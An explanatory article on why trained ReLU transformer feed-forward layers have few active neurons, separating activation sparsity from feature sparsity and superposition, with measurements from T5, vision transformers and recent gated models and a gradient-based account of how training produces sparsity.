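# ReLU activation sparsity in transformer feed-forward layers and the separation of superposed features

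## What are neurons, features, sparsity and superposition?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layer maps the token's vector to a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and maps the result back to the original width. In some transformers, that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

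In a trained ReLU feed-forward layer, most of the hidden numbers are exactly zero on any given token. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal computations mean, often connect this fact with the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting concepts share dimensions. A common account of the connection combines claims from different papers about different quantities, which the vocabulary makes easy to confuse. It holds that the zeros remove the confusion between concepts that sharing causes, and that in a layer with few active neurons, each neuron stands for a single concept.

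### The feed-forward layer as a sum of neurons

With ReLU as the nonlinearity, the layer computes

$$f(x) = V\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Kx + b)$$

Here x is the token's vector, K is a matrix with one row per hidden neuron, b holds one number (a bias) per neuron, and V has one column per neuron. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In T5-Base, a Google language model that Li, You and colleagues studied in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), x has 768 numbers and the hidden layer has 3,072.

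Because ReLU acts on each hidden number separately, the matrix formula is the same thing as a sum over neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron therefore has a read direction k_i (its row of K), a threshold −b_i, and a write direction v_i (its column of V). The dot product k_i · x measures how far the token's vector points along the read direction. Adding the bias gives the pre-activation. If the pre-activation is positive, the neuron adds that multiple of v_i to the output; if it is zero or negative, the neuron adds nothing at all. (Many models also add a constant vector to the output, which does not depend on which neurons fire.)

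If a neuron has read direction (0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.5, the input (1, 1) gives a dot product of 1.4 and a pre-activation of 0.9, so the neuron contributes 0.9 times its write direction. The input (1, −1) gives a dot product of −0.2 and a pre-activation of −0.7, which ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron contributes nothing. A more negative bias raises the threshold that the dot product must exceed for the neuron to activate. Li and colleagues write the layer without a bias, so every threshold is zero.

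The letters K and V stand for keys and values. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the formula nearly matches that of an older device, the neural memory, which compares an input with stored keys and adds up the matching values. The paper conjectured that each key captures a pattern, or a set of patterns, in the preceding text, and that the corresponding value represents the tokens likely to follow. The formula doesn't require a read direction to match only one kind of input, so a single key could capture several patterns.

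From here on, "neuron" means one coordinate of the hidden layer after the ReLU. A neuron is active on a token when its value is positive.

### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a token belonging to a person's name. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat", which seems wrong. It could be any property that people understand, but a model might use properties that nobody understands yet. Or it could be any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

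The mathematics needs something more definite, and usually gets it by modelling each feature as a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction w_i and is present with strength c_i, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i c_i\, w_i$$

In word embeddings, the vectors that models assign to words, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. A feature can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, as long as the activation vector is a sum of feature directions weighted by each feature's strength.

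The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, so they can inspect each feature's direction. In a trained language model, the features are unknown, and researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions. Any claim that a neuron in a trained model "represents one feature" is uncertain because it depends on these estimates.

### Superposition and interference

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than n features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues traced the idea in neural networks to work on word embeddings by Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be the sum of one vector for each meaning.

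Overlap has a cost. Suppose all the directions have length 1, and a later part of the network reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with w_i. It gets

$$w_i \cdot h = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the correct reading, and the sum is interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions are not at right angles to w_i. For example, if five features in two dimensions point to the corners of a regular pentagon and only one is active, with strength 1, it produces false readings of about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the two features across from it.

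The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a wide layer could in principle hold very many features with only a little interference between any two. But this interference adds up when many features are active at once, so the theory depends heavily on how often features occur together.

Definitions of superposition have become stricter since 2022. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), requires that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder (any procedure that maps h back to the feature strengths) recover each feature to within a stated error. The second condition excludes cases where the directions overlap but the information is lost. It also means that whether features count as superposed depends on the decoder, since one with a nonlinear step such as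 ReLU may recover features that a weighted sum cannot.

Features can share dimensions in the token's vector x, in the hidden layer, or in both. In T5-Base, x has 768 numbers, and each neuron takes x as input. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, one for each neuron.

### Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text, in a transformer with a single block and 512 hidden neurons. This neuron's activation alone is not enough to tell which of the four is present. The network can still use such a neuron because the other neurons active on the same token might distinguish between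 them.

The neuron might instead track a single property that people have failed to recognise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Softmax Linear Units* that they cannot rule this out even for a vision neuron that responds to cat heads, cat paws and the fronts of cars. They find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features, and most later work rests on the same assumption.

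The same paper distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, a hypothesis about its cause. The two terms are often confused. Superposition implies polysemanticity, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must take part in representing more than one feature. But polysemanticity can occur without superposition, for example when a layer has two neurons and represents two features, each spread across both neurons.

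Let the first feature lie along the first neuron's axis, and the second feature along the second's. Each neuron then reports one feature, and both are monosemantic. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The first feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and the second along (−0.71, 0.71), so the neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.71\,(c_1 - c_2), \qquad h_2 = 0.71\,(c_1 + c_2)$$

Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still at right angles, so reading along either one gives that feature's strength with no interference. The two features occupy two dimensions, and neither is in superposition. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition should be defined by the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change, rather than by what single neurons respond to. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, had already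 set the rotated code aside as a trivial way to spread a representation over neurons. The AI Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction in its title.

The example must be adjusted for ReLU neurons because their outputs cannot be negative, whereas h_1 above is negative whenever the second feature is stronger. For feature strengths between 0 and 1, adding 1 to both neurons' values fixes this, and a decoder can subtract it again. However, both neurons are then active on every input. The rotation therefore proves that the two concepts differ, but it doesn't show what happens in a layer where few neurons fire. Applying ReLU to each neuron separately also distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions (researchers call this a privileged basis), which may make features more likely to align with neurons.

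### Two meanings of "sparsity"

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is present in the data. For example, the toy-model paper notes that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Bricken and colleagues put text in Arabic script at 0.13% of their model's training tokens. In the toy models, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The experimenters train networks at different values of S to see how the arrangement of features changes.

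A network has activation sparsity when few of its neurons are nonzero on a given token. Li and colleagues measure it as the percentage of nonzero entries in the hidden layer, and find about 3% on average in T5-Base. In such measurements on language models, a lower percentage means greater sparsity. The toy-model paper uses the opposite convention, in which "90% sparsity" means that each feature is absent from 90% of inputs. Stating activation sparsity as the share of active neurons avoids confusing the two conventions.

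Sparse features and sparse activations can each occur without the other. In a layer with 3,072 neurons and 100,000 features, each present on one token in a thousand, an average token has 100 features. If each feature switches on 50 neurons picked at random, about 80% of the layer will be active, although every feature is rare. In a second layer, with 100 neurons, two neurons might carry one feature each while the other 98 never fire. If each feature is present on half of all tokens, an average of 1% of the layer is active, although neither feature is rare. These cases are invented, and real layers presumably lie somewhere in between, but they show that we can't infer one kind of sparsity just by measuring the other.

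Feature sparsity and neuron sparsity are related in theory. A neuron reserved for a very rare feature is almost always inactive. Four equally rare features that never occur together can share one neuron, which then fires four times as often but is still almost always inactive. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between how rarely features occur and how rarely neurons fire. Counting active neurons does not distinguish the shared neuron from one reserved for a single feature that is four times as common.

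### The account as three claims

Put together, the account says that ReLU leaves few neurons active, that its threshold strips out interference, and that each neuron still active therefore stands for one feature. Taken apart, it contains these claims:

- (a) ReLU and training leave few neurons active on any given token.
- (b) A threshold can read apart overlapping features that are rarely active together.
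- (c) Fewer active neurons means neurons that each respond to one feature.

Claim (a) is based on measurements by Li and colleagues, who counted nonzero activations in trained language and vision transformers, extending an earlier paper's observation. They were struck that the sparsity appeared without anyone designing for it. The claim is about how many neurons are active, not what those neurons represent.

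Claim (b) comes from the toy-model paper, in which Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data and argued that a nonlinear function, helped by a negative bias, can filter out small amounts of interference. The argument depends on feature sparsity. It is related to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long vector from fewer measurements than it has entries when most of the entries are zero.

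Claim (c) began as a design idea. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units* proposed a new activation function for transformers and listed approximate sparsity among the properties that might reduce polysemanticity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, published that September, Elhage and colleagues reported that training with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the hidden activations, eliminated superposition in their toy models but increased the loss. They expected that something similar could work in real networks, though not trivially. A year later, Bricken and colleagues restated the strategy as "creating models without superposition, perhaps by encouraging activation sparsity", and reported the results of trying it.

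## How does ReLU make activations sparse, and how sparse are they?

Claim (a) is the easiest of the three to check, because ReLU outputs exact zeros, which anyone who can run a model can count. Most people who have counted them want to reduce the computation that models need. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so a program can skip the multiplications that involve it. This saves a lot of computation when a high share of neurons are at zero.

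### The threshold as a hyperplane

A neuron's pre-activation, k_i · x + b_i, is zero on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The neuron is active for every token vector on the side that its read direction k_i points towards. ReLU outputs zero for vectors on the other side or on the hyperplane itself.

The read direction sets the tilt of the hyperplane, and the bias sets its position. The hyperplane lies −b_i/|k_i| from the origin, measured along k_i, where |k_i| is the length of the read direction. A more negative bias moves it further out and leaves fewer token vectors beyond it. The example neuron, with read direction (0.6, 0.8) and bias −0.5, has its boundary 0.5 from the origin. The input (1, 1) has a dot product of 1.4 with the read direction, so it lies beyond the boundary and the neuron fires. If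 the bias drops to −1.5, the boundary moves out to 1.5 and the neuron no longer fires on that input.

A layer with 3,072 neurons has 3,072 of these hyperplanes, which together divide the space of token vectors into regions. All inputs in a region activate the same neurons, so the layer acts on them as a linear function plus a constant. When an input crosses a single hyperplane, one neuron switches on or off. The share of neurons active on a token is the share of hyperplanes with the token on their positive side.

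If a layer has no biases, every hyperplane passes through the origin. The vectors x and −x then activate opposite sets of neurons, so if token vectors were spread symmetrically around the origin, each neuron would be active about half the time. Such a layer can still be sparse, because token vectors need not be centred on the origin. If their mean is μ, a neuron's mean pre-activation is

$$m = k_i \cdot \mu + b_i$$

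This is negative if the bias is negative enough, if the read direction points away from μ, or through a combination of the two. Li and colleagues write the layer without a bias, so the sign depends only on the read direction and μ.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation varies from token to token like a Gaussian (bell-shaped) variable with mean m and standard deviation s. We can write it as m + s·g, where g is a standard Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The neuron is active when g is greater than −m/s. Because the bell curve is symmetric, this has probability

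$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi(m/s)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

When the mean m is 0, the neuron is active on 50% of tokens, whatever the standard deviation s. Lowering the mean to −s cuts this to 16%, and lowering it to −1.88s cuts it to 3%. Lowering it by about another 0.45 standard deviations cuts it to 1%. A modest shift in its pre-activations can therefore make a network very sparse without any neuron being permanently off. When the mean is negative, reducing s also makes the neuron fire less often.

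The formula describes one neuron, and a layer's average can hide large differences between neurons. If half of the neurons have m = −s and the other half have m = −3s, the first half is active on 15.9% of tokens and the second on 0.1%, so the layer's average is 8.0%. If all of them had m = −2s, the average ratio of mean to spread would be the same, but the layer's average would be only 2.3%.

Real pre-activations seem to be close enough to Gaussian for the formula to be useful. Li and colleagues plotted them for a ReLU version of BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. The mean was zero at the start of training and quickly became negative. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the pre-activations of all the neurons in a layer on a single token, for two tokens and four depths in a trained model. A Gaussian curve fitted the distributions closely.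 The formula is used slightly differently here, because m and s are the mean and spread across neurons, and Φ(m/s) gives the share of the layer that a zero threshold would leave active on that token.

### The measurements on T5

Li and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. They trained T5-Base, which has 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers, to reconstruct missing stretches of web text, and counted nonzero activations during training. About 50% of neurons were active at initialisation, which matches the Gaussian formula for a mean of zero. By the end of training, the average over all layers was 2.7%, or about 83 of the 3,072 neurons. (Their abstract gives 3.0% for the same model.) The densest layer had 12.0% active (about 369 neurons) and the sparsest had 1.1% (about 34).

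The share of active neurons was almost the same on held-out text as on the training data, so the sparsity is not limited to text the model has already seen. In ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, 6.3% of neurons were active on average, and in two sizes of BERT the share was below 10%. The first few and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones.

Li and colleagues also varied the width and depth of T5 separately. Wider layers had a lower percentage of active neurons but a higher number of them, because the percentage fell more slowly than the width grew. The claim that larger models are sparser is therefore true only of the percentage. The percentage matters for skipping multiplications, but anyone trying to read off what a layer is doing on a particular token has more active neurons to examine in the wider model.

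The effect of depth is less clear. Many middle layers of a 32-layer T5 had less than 1% of their neurons active, while every layer of the shallower models had more than 1%, and Li and colleagues concluded that deeper models are "arguably" sparser. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) confirmed the effect of width but found no clear trend in per-token sparsity across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers. These models were decoder-only and shallower than the deepest T5, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

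### Firing rates and dead neurons

An average of 3% could come from very different activation patterns. In the extreme case, the same 3% of neurons might be active on every token and the rest never active. Calling the layer "sparse" would then be misleading, because it would effectively be a small dense network.

To rule this out, Li and colleagues took a pretrained T5-Base model and recorded how often each neuron in its first encoder layer fired over 409,600 tokens. A few neurons were active about half the time, but around 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of tokens. 99% of neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens, and none were dead, since even the least active neuron fired on around 0.001% of tokens, or about four times in the sample. They report that the other layers looked qualitatively similar.

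As that last neuron shows, whether a neuron appears dead depends partly on the sample. If tokens were independent, a live neuron with a firing rate of 0.001% would have about a 92% chance of staying at zero throughout a sample of 8,192 tokens, and so of being mistaken for a dead one.

Wild and Anderson trained a six-layer transformer with 32,768 neurons per layer to predict the next token of web text. They measured the share of neurons active on an average token, the share active at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and the share active at least once in a batch of 16 sequences.

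| Layer | Active on an average token | Active at least once in 512 tokens | Active at least once in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers are similarly sparse by the usual measure, with 4.1% and 3.0% of neurons active per token. But the first layer draws its active neurons from a pool of about 4,400, and the last layer from a pool of about 31,300. Among neurons that fire at least once in a sequence, the median neuron is active on 13.5% of tokens in the first layer and 0.6% (about three tokens in 512) in the last. So the first layer of this model is fairly close to the small dense network described above, while the last layer is sparse in the stronger sense that almost all its neurons fire but hardly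 any fire often.

Comparison with T5 suggests that sample size isn't the main reason 87% of the first-layer neurons never fired. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens would fire about 82 times in a batch of 8,192, and 99% of the neurons in T5's first layer fire at least that often. If the new model's first layer had resembled T5's, nearly all of its neurons would have fired in the batch. The two models differ in width, architecture and training, and at least one training setting has a large effect. When Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate (the size of training steps) to a third of its usual value, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13.3% to 37.4%.

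Some silent neurons became active during training. In the last layer, this happened to 12.2% of neurons between the first batch and the end. In the first layer, almost all the changes were in the opposite direction, with 83.8% of neurons active at the start and inactive at the end.

Wild and Anderson then tested whether the unused neurons mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, they listed every neuron that was inactive in the current batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total, and forced those neurons to stay at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ measurably from an ordinary run, whereas forcing the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero made performance collapse. The test does not show that the inactive neurons were dead in the strict sense, because a neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens would also have very little effect on overall accuracy.

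In another experiment, Wild and Anderson counted the neurons in use in each layer and trained a new model with layers of exactly those sizes. Each layer again used roughly the same fraction of its neurons. The first layer, for example, had used 7,455 of 32,768 neurons and now used 1,364 of 7,455. The smaller model also performed substantially worse. The unused neurons are therefore not spare capacity that a better-sized layer would lack, and the fraction in use depends on more than the number of neurons the task requires.

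### Squared ReLU in recent models

Most large language models have moved away from ReLU, but a close relative, squared ReLU, has come back into use. It computes max(0, z)², which is zero exactly where ReLU is zero, so its sparsity can also be measured by counting zeros. NVIDIA's Nemotron models use it, as does Modded-NanoGPT, an open project for training small language models quickly.

In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured activation sparsity because they wanted to store activations more compactly during training by leaving out the zeros. In Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that combines feed-forward and attention layers with a third kind called Mamba, 7.3% of activations were nonzero. This share hardly varied between batches of text, reaching 8.2% in the densest of 256. The 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT started training with about 50% of its neurons active,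 like T5, and the share fell quickly to 18%.

In the Gaussian formula, 7.3% corresponds to a mean about 1.5 standard deviations below zero, and 18% to a mean about 0.9 below. Both models are less sparse than T5-Base, at 2.7%. The larger of the two is sparser, but the models differ so much in architecture, data and length of training that size may not explain the gap. The measurements do show that newer models with squared ReLU also end up with only a small minority of their neurons active.

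### GELU and gated layers

GELU and SiLU, which replaced ReLU in most large models, are smooth functions. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), and SiLU multiplies it by 1/(1 + e^−z). Both are close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, but neither is exactly zero over a whole range of inputs, as ReLU is. At z = −1, GELU gives −0.16 and SiLU gives −0.27. At z = −3, they give −0.004 and −0.14. Nearly 100% of neurons in a layer with either function would therefore count as active if "active" meant nonzero, even if most pre-activations were negative.

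The pre-activations may well be lopsided. When Li and colleagues trained BERT with GELU instead of ReLU, the distribution of pre-activations in the first layer looked much the same. With tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so does not send negative inputs to zero, the distribution was different, the network was not sparse, and accuracy was significantly worse.

Many current models also use a gated layer, which gives each neuron two read directions:

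$$h_i = (u_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)$$

Only the second factor, the gate, goes through the activation function σ. When σ is SiLU, this is the SwiGLU layer. Because h_i is near zero if either factor is small, it can be near zero even when the gate is large. It can also be strongly negative, which a ReLU neuron's output never is. No single hyperplane separates the inputs for which h_i is far from zero from the rest.

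Researchers therefore need another definition of sparsity, and the usual approach is to set small activations to zero and check the effect on the model. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. Take a layer with the values 5, −3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, whose absolute values sum to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps the first three values, so 60% of the layer stays active. With p = 0.8, it keeps the first two, or 40%.

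They apply the same p to every layer of a model and lower it until the model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion benchmarks falls below 99% of the original. The model's "critical sparsity" is the largest share of activations they can delete before this happens. The table instead shows the share that must be kept, for the full neuron values h_i, the gates alone, and the token vector x that enters the layer.

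| Model | Neuron values | Gates | Input vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 49.8% | 77.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 25.9% | 47.0% | 49.2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 55.6% | 73.5% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 48.1% | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.5% | 82.8% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.3% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.3% | 59.8% | 45.9% |

Larger models can generally lose a greater share of their activations, although the trend has exceptions, such as the two largest Qwen models.

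These numbers are not directly comparable with the ReLU counts, because the ReLU counts measure how many activations are zero, while these measure how many could be set to zero with little loss in performance. But deleting the zeros of a ReLU layer doesn't change its output, so under the same test T5-Base would need to keep at most 2.7% of its activations on average. Gemma3-27B needs about 26%. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on sparsity, because a method tuned to each layer might delete more, but it would have to delete far more to match T5-Base.

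The last column of the table is a reason to be careful in interpreting this kind of sparsity. No activation function acts on x just before it enters the layer, and nothing pushes its entries towards zero. Yet in most of these models, Szatkowski and colleagues could delete as much of x as of the gates, or more. Many vectors in a large network can apparently survive deletion, and the thresholding in claim (a) can't explain this.

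The share of neuron values a model needs also depends on the test. LLaDA-8B, a language model that produces a whole passage at once and refines it over several steps, needed about 17% on a benchmark of physical common sense and about 49% on one that asks what a pronoun refers to. Training to follow instructions lowered the share from 26% to 16% in Gemma3-27B but raised it from 29% to 40% in Qwen2.5-3B, although Szatkowski and colleagues describe the effect of such training as consistent across the model families.

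### Imposing sparsity with a threshold

If a gated layer doesn't produce zeros by itself, its designers can add a step that does. In the Spark Transformer, You and colleagues fix the share of active neurons in advance and work backwards to the threshold. For a layer with d neurons, of which they want about k to be active, the threshold is

$$\theta = \text{mean}(z) + \text{std}(z)\cdot Q(1 - k/d)$$

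Here z is the list of the layer's pre-activations on one token, and Q is the inverse of Φ. The layer replaces each pre-activation with max(0, z_i − θ). This is a ReLU with a bias of −θ, except that the bias is the same for all neurons and changes from token to token. For a target of 8%, Q(0.92) is about 1.41, so a neuron is active if its pre-activation is more than 1.41 standard deviations above the layer's average.

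You et al. built this threshold into Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model and trained it from scratch with 13,824 neurons per layer. About 8% of neurons were active at both the start and end of training. In T5 the sparsity developed during training, whereas here the threshold sets it, so the measurement only confirms that the threshold works. In short training runs, quality was about the same for any target between 5% and 10% active neurons, and worse at 3%.

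On standard benchmarks the finished model scored 0.9% below the original Gemma-2. This good result depends partly on how the Spark layer splits the token vector in two, using only the first 1,024 of its 2,304 numbers to decide which neurons are active. When You and colleagues added thresholds to the feed-forward and attention layers of Gemma-2 without splitting the vectors, the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was notably higher and the gap kept growing. They had introduced the split to save computation and were surprised that it helped quality.

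### The cost of going back to ReLU

A simpler way to get exact zeros is to go back to ReLU. When Li and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU in the vision transformer so that they could count zeros, accuracy on an image benchmark with 21,000 classes fell only slightly, from 47.78% to 47.58%.

For language models, the best-known attempt is *ReLU Strikes Back*. Mirzadeh et al. trained one model with ReLU from the start and converted others by switching the activation function of a finished model to ReLU and training it a little longer. The later method ProSparse adds a penalty on the size of the activations during the extra training. You et al. report both sets of results alongside their own.

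| Method | Model | Active neurons | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU from the start | OPT 1.3B | 7% | −2% |
| Switch to ReLU, then train further | Falcon 7B | 6% | −2.5% |
| Switch to ReLU, then train further | Llama 7B | 38% | −1.9% |
| ProSparse | Llama 2 7B | 12% | −1.1% |
| ProSparse | Llama 2 13B | 12% | −1.4% |
| Spark Transformer | Gemma-2 2B | 8% | −0.9% |

Each group used its own benchmarks, so score differences of a percentage point between the rows don't mean much. The differences in sparsity are harder to dismiss, because the same change of activation function left 6% of neurons active in Falcon and 38% in Llama, after extra training that amounted to only 2% or 3% of the original training. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, but it doesn't ensure that most pre-activations are negative. The penalty in ProSparse brought the share of active neurons down to 12%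 in Llama 2.

You et al. are more pessimistic about ReLU than these figures suggest. They trained versions of Gemma-2 2B with ReLU and with squared ReLU for a sixth of the usual number of steps. The ReLU version had what they call a large loss of quality. The squared ReLU version had better quality, but too many of its neurons stayed active to save as much computation as they wanted. However, they judged these versions by training loss alone, and they report in the same paper that a small gap in training loss between Gemma-2 and the Spark Transformer made little difference on benchmarks. The gap for ReLU was bigger, and it is unknown how much of it would have remained after full training or shown up in benchmark scores.

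## Why does training make ReLU activations sparser?

ReLU on its own leaves about half of a layer's neurons active, as in T5-Base at initialisation. Training reduced that share to 2.7%, which ReLU alone does not explain. If the sparsity came from structure in the training data, a small number of active neurons would suggest that the network had found that structure, but if it came from the training process itself, it would appear whatever the data contained.

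Li and colleagues tested three data-related explanations for the sparsity by removing each supposed cause and checking whether the sparsity disappeared. The first is that the labels cause it, because they sort millions of images into classes and so allow a compact description of the dataset. The second is that the inputs cause it, because natural images and text vary in far fewer ways than their raw size would allow. The third is that the network has more capacity than it needs and fits its training data using only a small part of each layer.

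### Training on random images and labels

The experiments used ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images, and ViT-B/16, a 12-layer image classifier with 6.3% of its neurons active after normal training.

Li and colleagues tested whether the labels cause the sparsity by replacing 50%, 70% or 100% of them with random classes. The network became sparser as the share of random labels rose to 70%. With 100% random labels, the first five layers became sparser and the other seven denser, but every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. These labels carry no information about the images, so the network can become sparse without meaningful labels.

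Another experiment tested whether the sparsity depends on structure in the images. Every image was replaced with independent random pixel values, which contain no edges, textures or objects and have no compact description. Every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. The first four layers were sparser than in the network trained on the original images, and the last few were denser.

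In both experiments the training set was fixed, so the network could memorise it. Each memorised image might then act as a rare feature of its own, and the sparse firing might reflect those features. The third experiment ruled out memorisation, although Li and colleagues designed it to test spare capacity. They generated a new random image and label every time, so that no pair was repeated, and trained for the same number of steps. No practical network could be large enough to fit this data. The first four layers were still sparser than normal, while the fifth to eighth had roughly 10% to 20% of their neurons active.

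Those middle layers were considerably denser than in the normal network, so spare capacity or repeated examples probably explain part of their usual sparsity. But 20% is still far below 50%. Li and colleagues concluded that labels, inputs and capacity all affect sparsity, but none fully explains it. All of these runs used image classifiers, so applying the conclusion to language models assumes that text behaves similarly.

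Spare capacity can't explain all of the sparsity, because in smaller experiments, networks too narrow to fit their training data were sparse too. Li and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 32 to 131,072 neurons on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on random versions of it. On a fixed random dataset, only a small share of neurons was active in the narrow networks, which could not fit the data. The share rose with width, peaked around the point where the network could start to fit the data, and fell again in wider networks.

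On unlimited random data, the share of active neurons was close to zero. A network does best on such data by giving the same output for every image, which it can do by silencing the hidden layer. In this case, sparse firing may mean that the network has nothing to represent.

### The gradient at the start of training

Li and colleagues found no full explanation in the data, so they turned to the training process. They proved that at initialisation, the gradient tends to push active neurons towards zero, whatever the inputs and labels are.

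The proof for squared error is short. Take the last hidden layer of a network, with pre-activations z_i and write directions v_i. The output is f = Σ ReLU(z_i) v_i, the target is y, and the loss is L = ½|f − y|². For an active neuron i, the gradient of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (f-y)\cdot v_i = z_i\,|v_i|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)\,(v_j\cdot v_i) - y\cdot v_i$$

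At initialisation, the write directions are random. They have mean zero, they are uncorrelated with each other, and they don't depend on the target or the pre-activations. The second and third terms therefore average to zero over random draws of the weights, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\right] = z_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[|v_i|^2\right]$$

For an untrained neuron, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to the activation z_i is z_i times the expected squared length of the neuron's write direction. For example, if z_i is 0.9 and the expected squared length is 2, the expected gradient is 1.8. The expected gradient is positive whenever z_i is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation on average. This happens because an untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output. The vector is as likely to point away from the target as towards it, and on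 average it adds to the squared error, so shrinking it reduces the expected error.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has the same property. An active neuron raises the predicted probability of the outputs to which it has large positive weights. Those outputs then contribute more to the gradient, which makes the gradient's expected value positive.

Training pushes active neurons down on average, but the same input doesn't push inactive neurons back up. The gradient for an inactive neuron is exactly zero, because small changes to a negative pre-activation don't affect the output of ReLU.

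The proof leaves a gap between small activations and exact zeros. The expected gradient is proportional to z_i, so it fades as the activation approaches zero, and this push alone would never take it below zero. But training changes weights, which all inputs share. If the gradient on input x is g, a step of size η changes the neuron's pre-activation on another input x′ by

$$-\eta\, g\,(x\cdot x' + 1)$$

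where the 1 comes from the bias. When token vectors have a direction in common, x · x′ tends to be positive, and a step that shrinks a strong activation on one token also lowers the neuron's pre-activation on many others. Suppose that a neuron has pre-activations of 2 and 0.1 on two inputs. Lowering its bias by 0.2 leaves it active on the first input and silences it on the second. This would also help to explain why the mean pre-activation in BERT became negative early in training.

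The proof holds only at initialisation, which is a more serious limit. After the first update, the write directions depend on the targets, so the last term, −y · v_i, no longer averages to zero. If a neuron's write direction has turned towards the target, this term is negative, and if it outweighs the others, gradient descent raises the activation. The proof also covers only the last hidden layer, whereas T5 became sparse at every depth. Li and colleagues acknowledge the limit to initialisation, but point out that the share of active neurons in T5 kept falling for some time before it levelled off.

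The early push toward sparsity doesn't determine how sparse a layer ends up, either. MLP-Mixer is an image classifier with two kinds of MLP: one processes each image patch separately, as in a transformer, and the other mixes information between patches. After training, the first kind was sparse, but the second had more than 50% of its neurons active. Li and colleagues suggest that the second kind had too few neurons, 384, for sparsity to develop. The gradient argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the width must matter for some other reason.

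### Flat minima and robustness

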